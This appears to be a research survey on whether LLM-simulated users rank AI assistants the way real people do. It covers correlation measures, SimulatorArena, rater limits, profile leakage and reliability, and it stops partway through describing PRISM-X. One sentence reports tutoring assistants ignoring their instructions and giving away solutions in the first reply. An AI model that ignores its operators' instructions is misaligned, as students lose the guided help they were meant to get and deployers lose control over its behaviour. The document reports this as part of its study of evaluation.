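# Validating simulated users against real humans: agreement on assistant ratings by conversation, by group and by assistant

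## What it means to validate a simulated user

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant, including requests, answers and complaints. Researchers use simulators to test assistants without recruiting people. A rater, usually a second language model, scores how well the assistant did. Validating a simulator means checking whether this setup leads to the same judgements of assistants that real people make.

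Assistants need testing in conversation because much of their work takes several turns. People rarely state everything they want in the first message. A student's misunderstanding emerges during tutoring, and someone writing a letter notices the wrong tone only after reading a draft. Zhang and Balog (2020), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, pointed out that testing single replies doesn't measure a system's overall usefulness or users' satisfaction with the flow of the dialogue. Some benchmarks send the assistant a fixed series of messages, so the second message is the same whether the first reply was excellent or useless.

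Using real people would solve this, but it is expensive and slow. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5.33 for each human conversation in mathematics tutoring and $6.50 in document writing, compared with roughly ten cents for a simulated one, and the human conversations took more than 20 minutes each. Human studies are also hard to repeat. A developer who wants to compare a new assistant with last year's has to recruit again, and the new participants may be stricter or more patient. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) names limited access to human users as an obstacle to both training and evaluating assistants.

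Simulated users are older than language models, but the early ones were narrow. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, note that earlier simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and suited only one form of recommendation, whereas a prompted language model can play a user in many domains. They describe the simulator's task as modelling

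$$P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi),$$

the probability of the user's next utterance $u_t$ given the conversation so far, $C_{t-1}$, and a description $\Psi$ of the person. The description may be a default that stands for an average user, a list of traits and interests, the name of a figure to imitate, or one individual's own history. Builders can put it in a prompt, or train the model further on real users' messages.

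### Simulator, assistant and rater

The simulator must have information that the assistant lacks. In mathematics tutoring, this might be which steps the student understands; in document writing, it might be a letter's purpose and how formal it should be. If the assistant had all this information at the start, it could finish the task without a conversation. Dou and colleagues include this asymmetry in their formal description of a turn. The simulator draws its next message from a probability distribution that depends on the user's private information, the user's writing style and the conversation so far. The assistant then draws its reply from its own distribution, which depends on the assistant's information, the same conversation and the simulator's new message. The assistant receives the user's private information only through the simulator's messages. After the last turn, the rater scores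 either the whole conversation or something taken from it, such as the finished document.

Studies use very different raters. Some use a language model that gives a mark from 1 to 10 on the same criteria that human users received. Others use fixed rules, such as checking that a shop's database ended in the correct state. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) derives the score from the simulated user's reactions. A language model labels each user turn, and the assistant gains a point whenever the user accepts its work or ends the session and loses one for each correction or rejection. The score is this total divided by the number of labelled reactions.

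Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, observe that language models stand in for users in two ways, by writing the user's turns and by judging the result. Most validation figures therefore measure the simulator and the rater together. A lenient rater can score a well-simulated conversation too high, and even a good rater cannot make up for a simulated user that gives away the solution in its second message.

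Researchers check the simulator against a human reference, which consists of ratings or rankings by real people. The quality of this reference also varies. In *SimulatorArena*, participants rated the assistants they had just talked to. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues took real users' reactions from about 1,000 sessions per assistant and labelled them with the same language model that labelled the simulated reactions. Users don't have to fill in a questionnaire with this method, but if the model mislabels reactions to one assistant in a consistent way, the error affects both the human and simulated results and makes the agreement look better than it is.

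### Realism, scores and ranking

Three different questions go under the name of validation:

- Does the simulator write like a person?
- Does it lead to the same scores?
- Does it lead to the same ranking of assistants?

One test of realism is whether people can tell simulated users from real ones. For *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of coding assistants, four annotators judged which session in each of 156 pairs had a real user and which had a simulated one. They mistook the simulated session for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements. The 95% confidence interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, but is also consistent with a modest ability to tell the two apart.

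Testing one specific behavior can reveal differences that a general impression may hide. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' real next messages with simulated ones in real conversations where the assistant had just openly challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users who replied pushed back in 20.5% of cases after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back in 27.1% of cases after either. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to the real pattern, so a finding about one simulator can't be assumed to hold for another.

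For scores and rankings, the object of comparison is no longer the user's messages but the verdict on the assistant. Let $M(A,U)$ be the measured performance of assistant $A$ with real users $U$, and $M(A,U^*)$ its performance with simulated users $U^*$. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, ask that the two be close:

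$$|M(A,U) - M(A,U^*)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the evaluator will tolerate. Zhang and Balog had earlier asked only for the right order. For any two assistants,

$$M(A_1,U) < M(A_2,U) \;\Rightarrow\; M(A_1,U^*) < M(A_2,U^*).$$

Bernard and Balog show the difference with a small example. Suppose two assistants score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator scores them 0.05 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the assistants correctly, but if these are success rates, anyone relying on the first simulator would believe that the better assistant succeeds four times in five, when it succeeds once in five.

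Simulated scores can be close to human scores and still rank assistants in the wrong order. If each simulated score may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the gap between two assistants may shrink by as much as $2\varepsilon$. With errors of up to half a point on a ten-point scale, the order is therefore guaranteed only for assistants that people score more than one point apart. A simulator can also rank every assistant correctly while getting every score wrong, for example by adding two points to each.

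A simulated user can write realistic messages and still fail to distinguish a better assistant from a worse one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a simulated user who wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One assistant delivered the logo and banner as image files, while another delivered only prompts to paste into a separate image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". Either reply could pass for a real person's, but the identical praise doesn't reflect the difference that the test was supposed to find. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) describes the same problem in research on search engines. One researcher finds that simulated clicks match real logs and calls the simulator realistic, while another uses a comparable simulator to compare search systems and gets rankings that differ from those of human assessors.

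The rest of this report focuses mainly on ranking, because evaluators often run these tests to choose between assistants or between two versions of one. It discusses realism and score levels where they are relevant to that choice.

### Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ

Rankings seldom match perfectly, so researchers summarise the match with a correlation coefficient. The three in common use all run from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement), but they respond to different things. Take five invented assistants, each with an average rating from people and an average rating from simulated conversations:

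| Assistant | Human score | Simulated score | Human rank | Simulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 7.6 | 8.4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 7.4 | 8.6 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5 | 5 |

The simulated scores are a point too high on average, and B and C have changed places.

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line when one set of scores is plotted against the other. With human scores $x_i$, simulated scores $y_i$ and means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$,

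$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The means are 7 and 8. The products in the numerator add up to 5.48, and the squared deviations in each set add up to 5.52, so r = 5.48/5.52 ≈ 0.99. The extra point doesn't affect r, because the formula subtracts each set's mean. The swap hardly changes it, since people rated B and C only 0.2 points apart.

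Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. When there are no ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an assistant's two ranks and $n$ is the number of assistants. B and C are each one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The size of the gaps between scores no longer counts. Because the formula squares the rank differences, one assistant that lands far from its proper place costs more than several that are each off by one.

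Kendall's τ goes through the assistants two at a time. If $C$ pairs stand in the same order in both lists and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Five assistants make ten pairs. Nine agree and one does not, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Without ties, the share of pairs ordered correctly is $(1+\tau)/2$, which here is 90%. Ties require a corrected version of τ. The best ranking agreement that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found among six simulators was τ = 0.67 over nine assistants. Assuming no ties, that simulator ordered 30 of the 36 pairs correctly.

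The same mistake thus gives 0.99, 0.90 or 0.80, depending on the coefficient. Readers need to know which coefficient a "correlation of 0.8" refers to before comparing it with another study's.

### Instance, intermediate and system level

What counts as one data point matters even more. The next table shows 18 invented pairs of ratings for three assistants, P, Q and R, on easy and hard tasks. In each pair, the left number is a person's rating and the right number is the rater's score for a simulated conversation on the same task.

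| Assistant | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10/10, 7/8, 10/6 | 7/10, 9/7, 5/7 |
| Q | 6/10, 10/10, 8/7 | 8/5, 4/5, 6/8 |
| R | 7/5, 9/8, 5/8 | 3/3, 5/6, 7/3 |

At the **instance level**, each of the 18 conversations is a data point, and Pearson's r is 0.41. Many pairs of ratings are far apart. For example, one person gave Q a 6 on an easy task where the simulated conversation received a 10.

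At the **intermediate level** the evaluator first averages the conversations within each group. A group, or cell, is here one assistant at one difficulty. The averages, again with people on the left, are:

| Assistant | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9.0/8.0 | 7.0/8.0 | 8.0/8.0 |
| Q | 8.0/9.0 | 6.0/6.0 | 7.0/7.5 |
| R | 7.0/7.0 | 5.0/4.0 | 6.0/5.5 |

The 18 points have become six, and r has risen to 0.87.

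At the **system level**, each assistant has one average, shown in the last column. This leaves three points, with an r of 0.94. P is first, Q second and R third in both columns, so Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both 1.

These calculations all use the same ratings. Within each cell of this example, the human and simulated ratings have no linear relation, and averaging hides this. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Predicting how a particular user would have rated a particular conversation requires agreement at the instance level. The averages are the relevant figures for choosing between P and Q, but there are far fewer of them, and a random ordering of three assistants would be correct one time in six.

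Dou and colleagues report agreement at all three levels and emphasize the intermediate one, which has 27 cells, one for each combination of nine assistants and three difficulties (or three types of document). Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also describe three levels, but theirs are separate properties rather than steps of averaging: ranking agreement, resemblance to users as a population, and faithfulness to the individual user.

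Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach opposite conclusions about simulated users, and they often measure agreement at different levels. Dou and colleagues call their simulators a "practical, scalable alternative to human evaluation" based on a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 across those 27 cells. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) call simulated users "unreliable proxies" after comparing a single assistant's success rates at several levels of task difficulty, so their study doesn't rank assistants.

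## How human and simulated conversations are paired and rated

Dou and colleagues report a correlation across 27 cells between people's ratings and a language model's scores for simulated conversations. By design, the human and simulated conversations share the same tasks and assistants, and most of the simulators also receive a description of the person whose rating the researchers want to match. What the correlation proves depends on how much information the simulator receives from the human conversation, which readers can check in the published prompts.

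### Collecting the human conversations

Dou and colleagues recruited 107 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Sixty-six took part in mathematics tutoring and 75 in document writing, so 34 did both. They accepted only experienced workers with an approval rate of at least 98%, checked each batch for careless work, and excluded about 6% of the workers.

Each participant in the tutoring task browsed a bank of 1,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition-style questions, and picked one that looked interesting but hard. In the writing task, participants chose to write a letter or email, a blog post or a creative piece. Before the conversation, they answered at least six planning questions, such as who the readers would be. The assistant never saw these answers, so participants had to give it that information themselves during the conversation.

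The software then assigned one of nine assistants at random. All nine were 2024-generation models, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. After the conversation, participants rated the interaction from 1 (very poor) to 10 (very good). Writers also rated the finished document on the same scale, and students submitted a final answer to their problem. The table gives the average human results for each assistant.

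| Assistant | Tutoring conversations kept | Tutoring rating | Correct final answers | Writing interaction rating | Final document rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 8.41 | 77.6% | 8.45 | 8.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 8.20 | 66.0% | 8.47 | 8.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 8.18 | 64.0% | 8.82 | 8.37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49 | 7.98 | 65.3% | 8.53 | 8.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 7.56 | 64.0% | 8.63 | 8.41 |
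| Mistral Large 2 | 50 | 7.20 | 70.0% | 8.49 | 8.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 6.70 | 50.0% | 8.67 | 8.20 |
| Phi-3 medium | 33 | 5.67 | 78.8% | 5.92 | 6.14 |
| Phi-3 small | 46 | 5.61 | 60.9% | 7.45 | 7.63 |

Of the 909 conversations, 459 are about documents (51 per assistant) and 450 are about mathematics (50 per assistant). Dou and colleagues removed 23 of the mathematics tutoring conversations because they lasted a single turn, which left 427. In most of the 23, the tutor had ignored its instructions and given away the solution in its first reply.

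Most of the removed conversations came from Phi-3 medium, which lost 17 of its 50. Phi-3 small lost four, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo lost one each. Phi-3 medium's rating of 5.67 therefore covers only the two-thirds of its conversations that got past the first turn. Because of the filter, the tutoring comparison also can't show whether a simulated student would react as a real one does when the tutor gives away the answer.

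Participants working with Phi-3 medium reached the correct answer more often than those using any other assistant, yet gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Its remaining conversations were short, averaging 4.1 turns compared with 7.8 overall, so it may still have revealed too much of the answer. A high rating and a correct answer are different outcomes, and Dou and colleagues check the simulators against both.

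### Building the simulated users

For each human conversation, the researchers generated a simulated one on the same problem or document topic. The paper's examples indicate that both conversations also used the same assistant, since each pair appears side by side under one assistant's name (GPT-4 Turbo for a tutoring problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a thank-you note). The instance-level comparison also depends on the assistant being the same, because it matches each person's rating of an assistant with the score from one simulated conversation.

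GPT-4o played the user in the main experiments. Dou and colleagues built four kinds of simulator.

The simplest prompt is **zero-shot**, meaning it contains no example conversations. For tutoring, it contains the problem and an instruction to act like a student who knows basic arithmetic but is struggling. For writing, it contains the document's goal and the user's planning notes, with an instruction to share them gradually. The model can end the conversation when it is satisfied or the exchange is not making progress.

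The second kind, **zero-shot with reasoning**, writes a thought before each message, for example about what the student still doesn't understand. The assistant sees only the message.

These two simulators write far too much, averaging 88 words per message without reasoning and 90 with it, while real students averaged about 16. The content differs too. In one example, the task is to count the pairs of positive integers whose harmonic mean is 20. The real student asked what a reciprocal was and guessed "5 and 15?". The simulated student had little need for a tutor who could explain reciprocals. It opened with the correct formula and later worked through six pairs of factors in a single message, discarding those that gave negative numbers.

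The third kind, **length control**, adds a range of message lengths to the prompt, slightly wider than the range in the human conversation. If a person's messages ran from 3 to 43 words, the simulator receives a range of 1 to 45. Length control brought the average message length in tutoring down to 21 words.

The fourth kind gives the simulator with reasoning a **user profile**, a written description of the individual who had the original conversation. A profile can have three parts, and the researchers tested them separately, together, and with or without length control:

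- **Knowledge or preferences.** In tutoring, this part lists the concepts needed for the problem and how well the student understands each one. In writing, it lists the user's wishes for the document, such as its tone or how a letter should end.
- **Writing style.** This covers grammar, spelling, vocabulary, punctuation and similar habits.
- **Interaction style.** This describes how the person behaves over several turns, including how often they ask for clarification and how they respond to corrections.

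To decide what a profile should describe, Dou and colleagues started with 21 general attributes of writing and interaction. They then had GPT-4o compare ten real conversations with simulated versions to look for further differences. This produced more than 60 attributes, which they condensed to 29 for tutoring and 28 for writing.

GPT-4o fills in each profile in a separate step. It reads the complete human conversation and writes two or three sentences about each attribute. The researchers instruct it not to quote the user's messages. For a student's knowledge, it first lists the concepts in the official solution, then marks each one as known well, partly understood, struggled with or not introduced. The researchers ask for the student's understanding at the start of the conversation, so that the simulated student doesn't begin with what the real one learned later.

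A profile can correct the style of a simulated conversation without making it follow the same course as the real one. In the harmonic mean example, the profile describes someone with undergraduate-level mathematics who is concise and asks targeted questions. The simulated student's messages become short, but after the tutor lists the solutions, the simulated student asks about ordered pairs in other kinds of problem, which the real student never did.

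### Correcting for strict and lenient people

People use a ten-point scale differently. One person gives an 8 to any acceptable assistant, while another saves it for the best they have used. If the first person rates assistant P and the second rates assistant Q, the raw ratings favor P because of how the two people use the scale.

Dou and colleagues therefore convert each human rating to a z-score, which expresses how far it lies from that person's own average:

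$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}.$$

Here $x$ is the rating, $\bar{x}$ is the average of all that person's ratings, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those ratings, a measure of their spread.

Suppose a lenient participant rates three conversations 8, 9 and 10. The average is 9 and the standard deviation is 1, so the z-scores are −1, 0 and +1. A strict participant gives 3, 5 and 7, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the z-scores are the same. If assistant P received the lenient participant's 8 and assistant Q received the strict participant's 7, P is one point ahead on the raw ratings. On z-scores, Q is ahead by two, because Q received the strict participant's highest rating and P received the lenient participant's lowest.

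The correction assumes that everyone rated an equally good mix of assistants. Someone who was assigned three weak ones and fairly rated them 5, 6 and 7 would also end up with −1, 0 and +1, so this person would be wrongly treated as strict and the weak assistants would look average. Random assignment makes such cases less common, but participants averaged only six or seven conversations each, so some must have had an uneven mix. An individual average would mean little for people with just one or two conversations, so Dou and colleagues pooled those people's ratings and used the group's average and standard deviation. This leaves differences in strictness within the group uncorrected.

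### Separating the rater's errors from the simulator's

A second GPT-4o model scores the assistant in each simulated conversation. When its score differs from the person's rating, the cause may be the simulated conversation or the rater's judgement. Different comparisons isolate the two:

| First score | Second score | Possible source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person's rating of their own conversation | Rater's score for the same conversation | The rater's judgement |
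| Rater's score for the human conversation | Rater's score for the simulated conversation | The conversation |
| Person's rating of their own conversation | Rater's score for the simulated conversation | Both |

Only the comparison in the last row validates a simulator, but it can't show where an error arose, so Dou and colleagues also made the comparison in the first row. They had five language models score the human conversations and chose GPT-4o, which agreed with people about as well as any of them. At the intermediate level, its correlation with human ratings was 0.83 for tutoring, 0.89 for the interaction in document writing and 0.83 for the final documents.

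These figures are a practical limit for any simulator that this rater scores. Even if a simulator reproduced every human conversation word for word, the correlation in tutoring would still be about 0.83, because the rater would be reading the original transcripts. A simulator could exceed that figure by luck or because information about the human rating had leaked into the simulation, but not by imitating the user better.

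With the best profile for each task, the GPT-4o simulator reached 0.77 in tutoring and 0.70 for the interaction in document writing. The tutoring result is close to the limit set by the rater, so it has little room for improvement. The gap is much larger in document writing, where the simulated conversations themselves probably cause more of the disagreement. Part of that gap may not come from the simulator, since a real person who repeated the task would also have a different conversation.

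The limit may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of five raters using the same human conversations on which they report its agreement. They also checked whether raters favor their own model when it is the assistant. GPT-4o gave its own tutoring the highest score, but the participants and three of the other raters also scored GPT-4o's tutoring highest. This check used conversations with human users, so it doesn't rule out a preference for conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the user's messages.

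Dou and colleagues state that the rater uses the same criteria as the participants. The scale labels match in tutoring, but they differ slightly for the interaction rating in document writing. Participants saw 3–4 described as "poor" and 5–6 as "average", whereas the rater's prompt describes 3–4 as "average" and 5–6 as "good". A rater who follows these labels would give lower numbers than a person with the same opinion. This affects comparisons of score levels much more than correlations.

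### What the shared tasks contribute

Participants chose their own problems and topics, so the nine assistants didn't face identical tasks. The researchers balanced the difficulty instead. Before filtering, each assistant had 8 problems at level 3 of the MATH dataset, 26 at level 4 and 16 at level 5, the hardest, as well as 17 documents of each type. But problems at the same level can still differ a good deal in difficulty, and with only eight conversations at level 3, one assistant may have received easier ones.

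This makes the human averages a poor basis for ranking assistants, and Dou and colleagues state that the dataset is meant for evaluating simulators. When they later used their simulators to compare 18 assistants, they used the same problems, topics and profiles for every assistant.

Unequal tasks can also affect the validation, because each simulated conversation repeats the task of its human counterpart. If an assistant got unusually easy problems, both its human and simulated ratings would probably rise. This would count as agreement in the correlation, although the assistant's quality didn't cause it. Giving every assistant the same tasks would reduce the effect, but participants could not then have chosen problems that interested them, and the researchers found that assigned tasks led to shallow conversations.

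### What a profile may carry over from the first conversation

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o writes the profiles after reading the whole human conversation, including everything the assistant did. Some attributes, such as spelling, probably depend very little on the assistant, but others depend on it heavily. The tutoring profile describes how the student expresses frustration or enthusiasm, how confident they are and how often they ask for further explanation. The writing profile records whether the user repeats a request, which a person may do out of habit or because the assistant ignored it the first time.

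Suppose a student grows frustrated with a confusing tutor and rates it 4. The profile based on that conversation describes someone who often expresses frustration. When the simulator plays this student with the same tutor, it complains. Dou and colleagues instruct the rater to use the student's feedback "as a gauge" of how helpful the tutor was, so the rater gives a low score, which agrees with the human rating. But some of that agreement came from the profile, and the simulated student might have complained about a good tutor as well.

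Averaging over many conversations doesn't remove this effect. The software assigned assistants at random, so naturally impatient people should be spread fairly evenly among them, and their impatience should largely cancel out. But a bad assistant frustrates more people, which lowers its human average and also produces more profiles of frustrated people, which lower its simulated average.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem formally and calls it look-ahead bias, meaning that the simulated user acts on information that became available only later in the original conversation. In the paper's example, a shopping assistant can recommend one of two products. Customers buy the better product 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. Researchers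 label each conversation with its outcome and train a simulator to behave like a customer with a given label. They then test a new assistant that always recommends the better product. Real customers would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated ones still buy only 50% of the time, because half of the labels record no purchase.

In the same example, a validation study can miss the fault. If the study replays each old conversation with its own label and the old assistant, the simulated customer buys whenever the real one did, so agreement is perfect. The simulator passes the test but still can't detect that the new assistant is better.

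For a conversation $\tau$ with any assistant, the size of the distortion is

$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_b(\hat z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}{P_b(\hat z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t, a_t)}\right].$$

The left side compares the conversation's probability with simulated users to its probability with real ones. On the right, $\hat z$ is the label, $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation before turn $t$, $u_t$ is the user's message and $a_t$ is the assistant's reply. The subscript $b$ marks probabilities from conversations with the old assistant, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the labels the conversation could receive. Each fraction divides the label's probability before the assistant's reply by its probability after the reply. If replies never affect the label, every fraction is 1 and there is no distortion. In the shopping example, the probability of a purchase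 is 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after the better product appears. The ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which reduces the true purchase rate of 0.8 to the simulated 0.5.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested simulated users with four assistants for buying shoes. They first trained a simulator on finished conversations and gave it the label of a user who ends up frustrated. Frustration appeared in 75% to 78% of the simulated conversations whether the assistant was soothing or irritating, compared with 8% to 13% among real users. They then simulated a user who started with little patience and whose mood changed in response to the assistant. Frustration varied from 10% with the most empathetic assistant to 39% with a dry, long-winded one, and the four assistants ranked in the same order as with real users.

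The argument made by Tennenholtz and colleagues applies only partly to SimulatorArena, which they cite as an example of the practice they criticize. Their mathematics concerns simulators trained on labelled conversations, whereas Dou and colleagues only prompted a model. SimulatorArena's profiles also describe behavior rather than outcomes, and its instructions about initial knowledge and quotation prevent some of the most obvious leaks.

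Prompting doesn't remove the risk. Tennenholtz and colleagues also prompted a model with profiles drawn from finished chatbot conversations. When a language model judged how well users matched their profiles, the simulated users scored 0.90 and the real people behind those profiles scored 0.72. Prompted simulators thus tend to exaggerate whatever the profile contains. If a profile mentions frustration, the simulated user may show it more consistently than the real person did.

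It is unknown how much leakage contributed to SimulatorArena's results. In tutoring, adding a profile to the simulator with reasoning raised the intermediate-level correlation from 0.61 to 0.77, and the most successful profile contained only interaction style, the part most exposed to the assistant's influence. Better imitation of students and leakage would both produce this pattern. Leakage of emotional reactions is a less convincing explanation in document writing, because length control alone reached 0.71, as high as the full profile, and a range of message lengths can carry very little information about how someone felt.

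Researchers have several ways to reduce the risk. *TRACER* (2026), a method for training simulators on business conversations, builds profiles from background records and the early part of the dialogue, with the final outcome hidden. This helps, but even an early message may be a reaction to the assistant's first reply. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares two uses of an earlier profiling method. One infers the profile from the conversation under test but leaves out example messages, and the other takes profiles from people outside the study. Outside profiles can't leak a participant's reaction, but there is also no way to match them to that participant's rating. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) first reconstructs the conversation a description came from, as SimulatorArena does, and then tests the descriptions on tasks that weren't used to write them.

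The most direct test for SimulatorArena would be to swap the assistants. Many participants talked to more than one, so researchers could take a person's profile from a conversation with one assistant, run the simulator with a different one, and compare the result with that person's own rating of the second assistant. If agreement stayed as high, the profiles would be describing the people, while a sharp drop would mean that part of the original agreement came from their reactions to the first assistant.

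## Agreement on single conversations

Dou and colleagues compare human and simulated scores for individual conversations, with 427 pairs of scores in mathematics tutoring and 459 in document writing. The table shows Spearman's ρ for seven of their simulators, with the human ratings converted to z-scores.

| Simulator | Tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.238 | 0.250 |
| Zero-shot with reasoning | 0.266 | 0.311 |
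| Length control | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| Profile: knowledge or preferences | 0.297 | 0.340 |
| Profile: interaction style | 0.358 | 0.329 |
| Full profile | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| Full profile with length control | 0.383 | 0.275 |

Every correlation is positive, but the simulated scores predict individual ratings only weakly. The highest correlation is 0.383, which squares to about 0.15, so that simulator's scores account for about 15% of the variation in how the human ratings rank. The same simulator has a Kendall's τ of 0.286, which means that, ignoring ties, it put about 64% of all pairs of conversations in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. Each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so the small differences between the better profiles mean little.

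The simulator and the rater don't cause all of this disagreement. Part of each human rating depends on things no simulator could know, which limits the agreement even an excellent simulator can reach.

### How much people disagree

Some pairs of participants in SimulatorArena happened to use the same assistant on the same problem or topic. Dou and colleagues found 186 such pairs in document writing and 34 in tutoring.

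In document writing, 78.5% of the pairs rated the interaction differently, and 41.9% differed by more than one point on the ten-point scale. They disagreed about as often on the finished documents. In tutoring, 85.3% gave different ratings and 55.9% differed by more than one point. In 35.3% of the tutoring pairs, one student reached the correct answer and the other didn't. The tutoring figures are rough because there are so few pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the 55.9% runs from about 40% to 71%.

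Some of this disagreement arises because some people rate more strictly than others, which the z-scores partly correct. Some comes from differences between the conversations. If one student asks for a definition and another guesses an answer, the same tutor may handle the first better. People also want different things, so a patient explanation may please one student and bore another. The same person might also give a 7 today and an 8 tomorrow for no particular reason. A simulator with a good profile could predict some of a person's habits and tastes, but not this random variation.

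A one-point disagreement matters more when the assistants' average ratings are close. In document writing, seven of the nine assistants had average interaction ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. Among these seven, the choice of assistant explains very little of the difference between a conversation rated 7 and one rated 10.

### How random error lowers a correlation

The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences rather than random error. If each score $X$ is the sum of a true value $T$ and an error, then

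$$R_X = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

A reliability of 1 means no error, and 0 means nothing but error. Random errors in two sets of scores don't affect how the scores vary together on average, but they do increase the spread of each set. A correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so errors pull it toward zero. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. With reliabilities $R_h$ for the human ratings and $R_s$ for the simulated scores,

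$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_s}.$$

Suppose reliability is 0.4 for the human ratings and 0.6 for the simulated scores, and the true correlation is 0.8. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × √0.24 ≈ 0.39, about the same as the best result in SimulatorArena. With the same reliabilities, a perfect true correlation would produce an observed correlation of 0.49.

The formula also works in reverse, and the answer depends heavily on the reliabilities:

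| Human reliability | Simulated reliability | Observed correlation | Implied true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The first row describes a good simulator and noisy ratings, and the second a mediocre simulator and fairly dependable ratings. Dou and colleagues report how often pairs of people differ, but this doesn't give the reliability of a single rating, so either description could fit their results.

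Reliability varies widely between studies, so a value from one can't safely be applied to another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses by language models, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55 for individual human ratings. In both studies, the raters judged the same fixed material, whereas each SimulatorArena participant judged their own conversation, which adds another source of variation.

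#### Two meanings of a human ceiling

A human ceiling can mean either the agreement another person would reach or the highest agreement mathematically possible, and the two can be far apart. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken fluency in a second language, compares automatic scores with the average of 80 trained raters. This average has a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect automatic score could reach a correlation of √0.979 ≈ 0.99 with it, while a single trained rater reached only about 0.6.

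SimulatorArena has only one human rating per conversation, which lowers both limits. In the fluency study, a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.371. Two such raters would correlate at about 0.37 with each other, while an error-free predictor would correlate at √0.371 ≈ 0.61 with either. A simulator can therefore agree with a person better than a second person does, simply because its ratings contain less random error.

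#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to the true values and to each other. It applies to Pearson's r, so it is only a rough guide for Spearman's ρ.

Leakage through the profiles would violate these assumptions in SimulatorArena. If a student's bad mood lowered both the human rating and, through the profile, the simulated score, the two errors would be correlated, and the observed correlation between the scores would be higher than the formula predicts.

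What counts as error also depends on the purpose. A researcher who estimates reliability from pairs of different people treats a student's lasting preference for short answers as error, although a good profile could predict it. A simulator with such a profile could therefore exceed the ceiling calculated from that reliability. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models as judges of AI on occupational tasks, estimates a reliability of 0.093 for average human ratings by occupation, which implies a maximum correlation of about 0.30. It rightly describes this limit as dependent on assumptions and not universal.

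### PRISM-X: simulated twins of 530 people

A better test would measure human consistency and simulator accuracy in the same experiment, with profiles that predate the conversations. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did both with participants from PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted AI to behave and rated chatbot replies. Two years later, 530 of them, living in 52 countries, took part in the new experiment.

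Each person compared four models:

- **Base:** the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, without further training.
- **Pooled:** the same model after training on the preferences of all PRISM participants together.
- **Personalised:** the same model after training on the same preferences, with an additional set of learned values for each participant.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model that received a written description of the participant.

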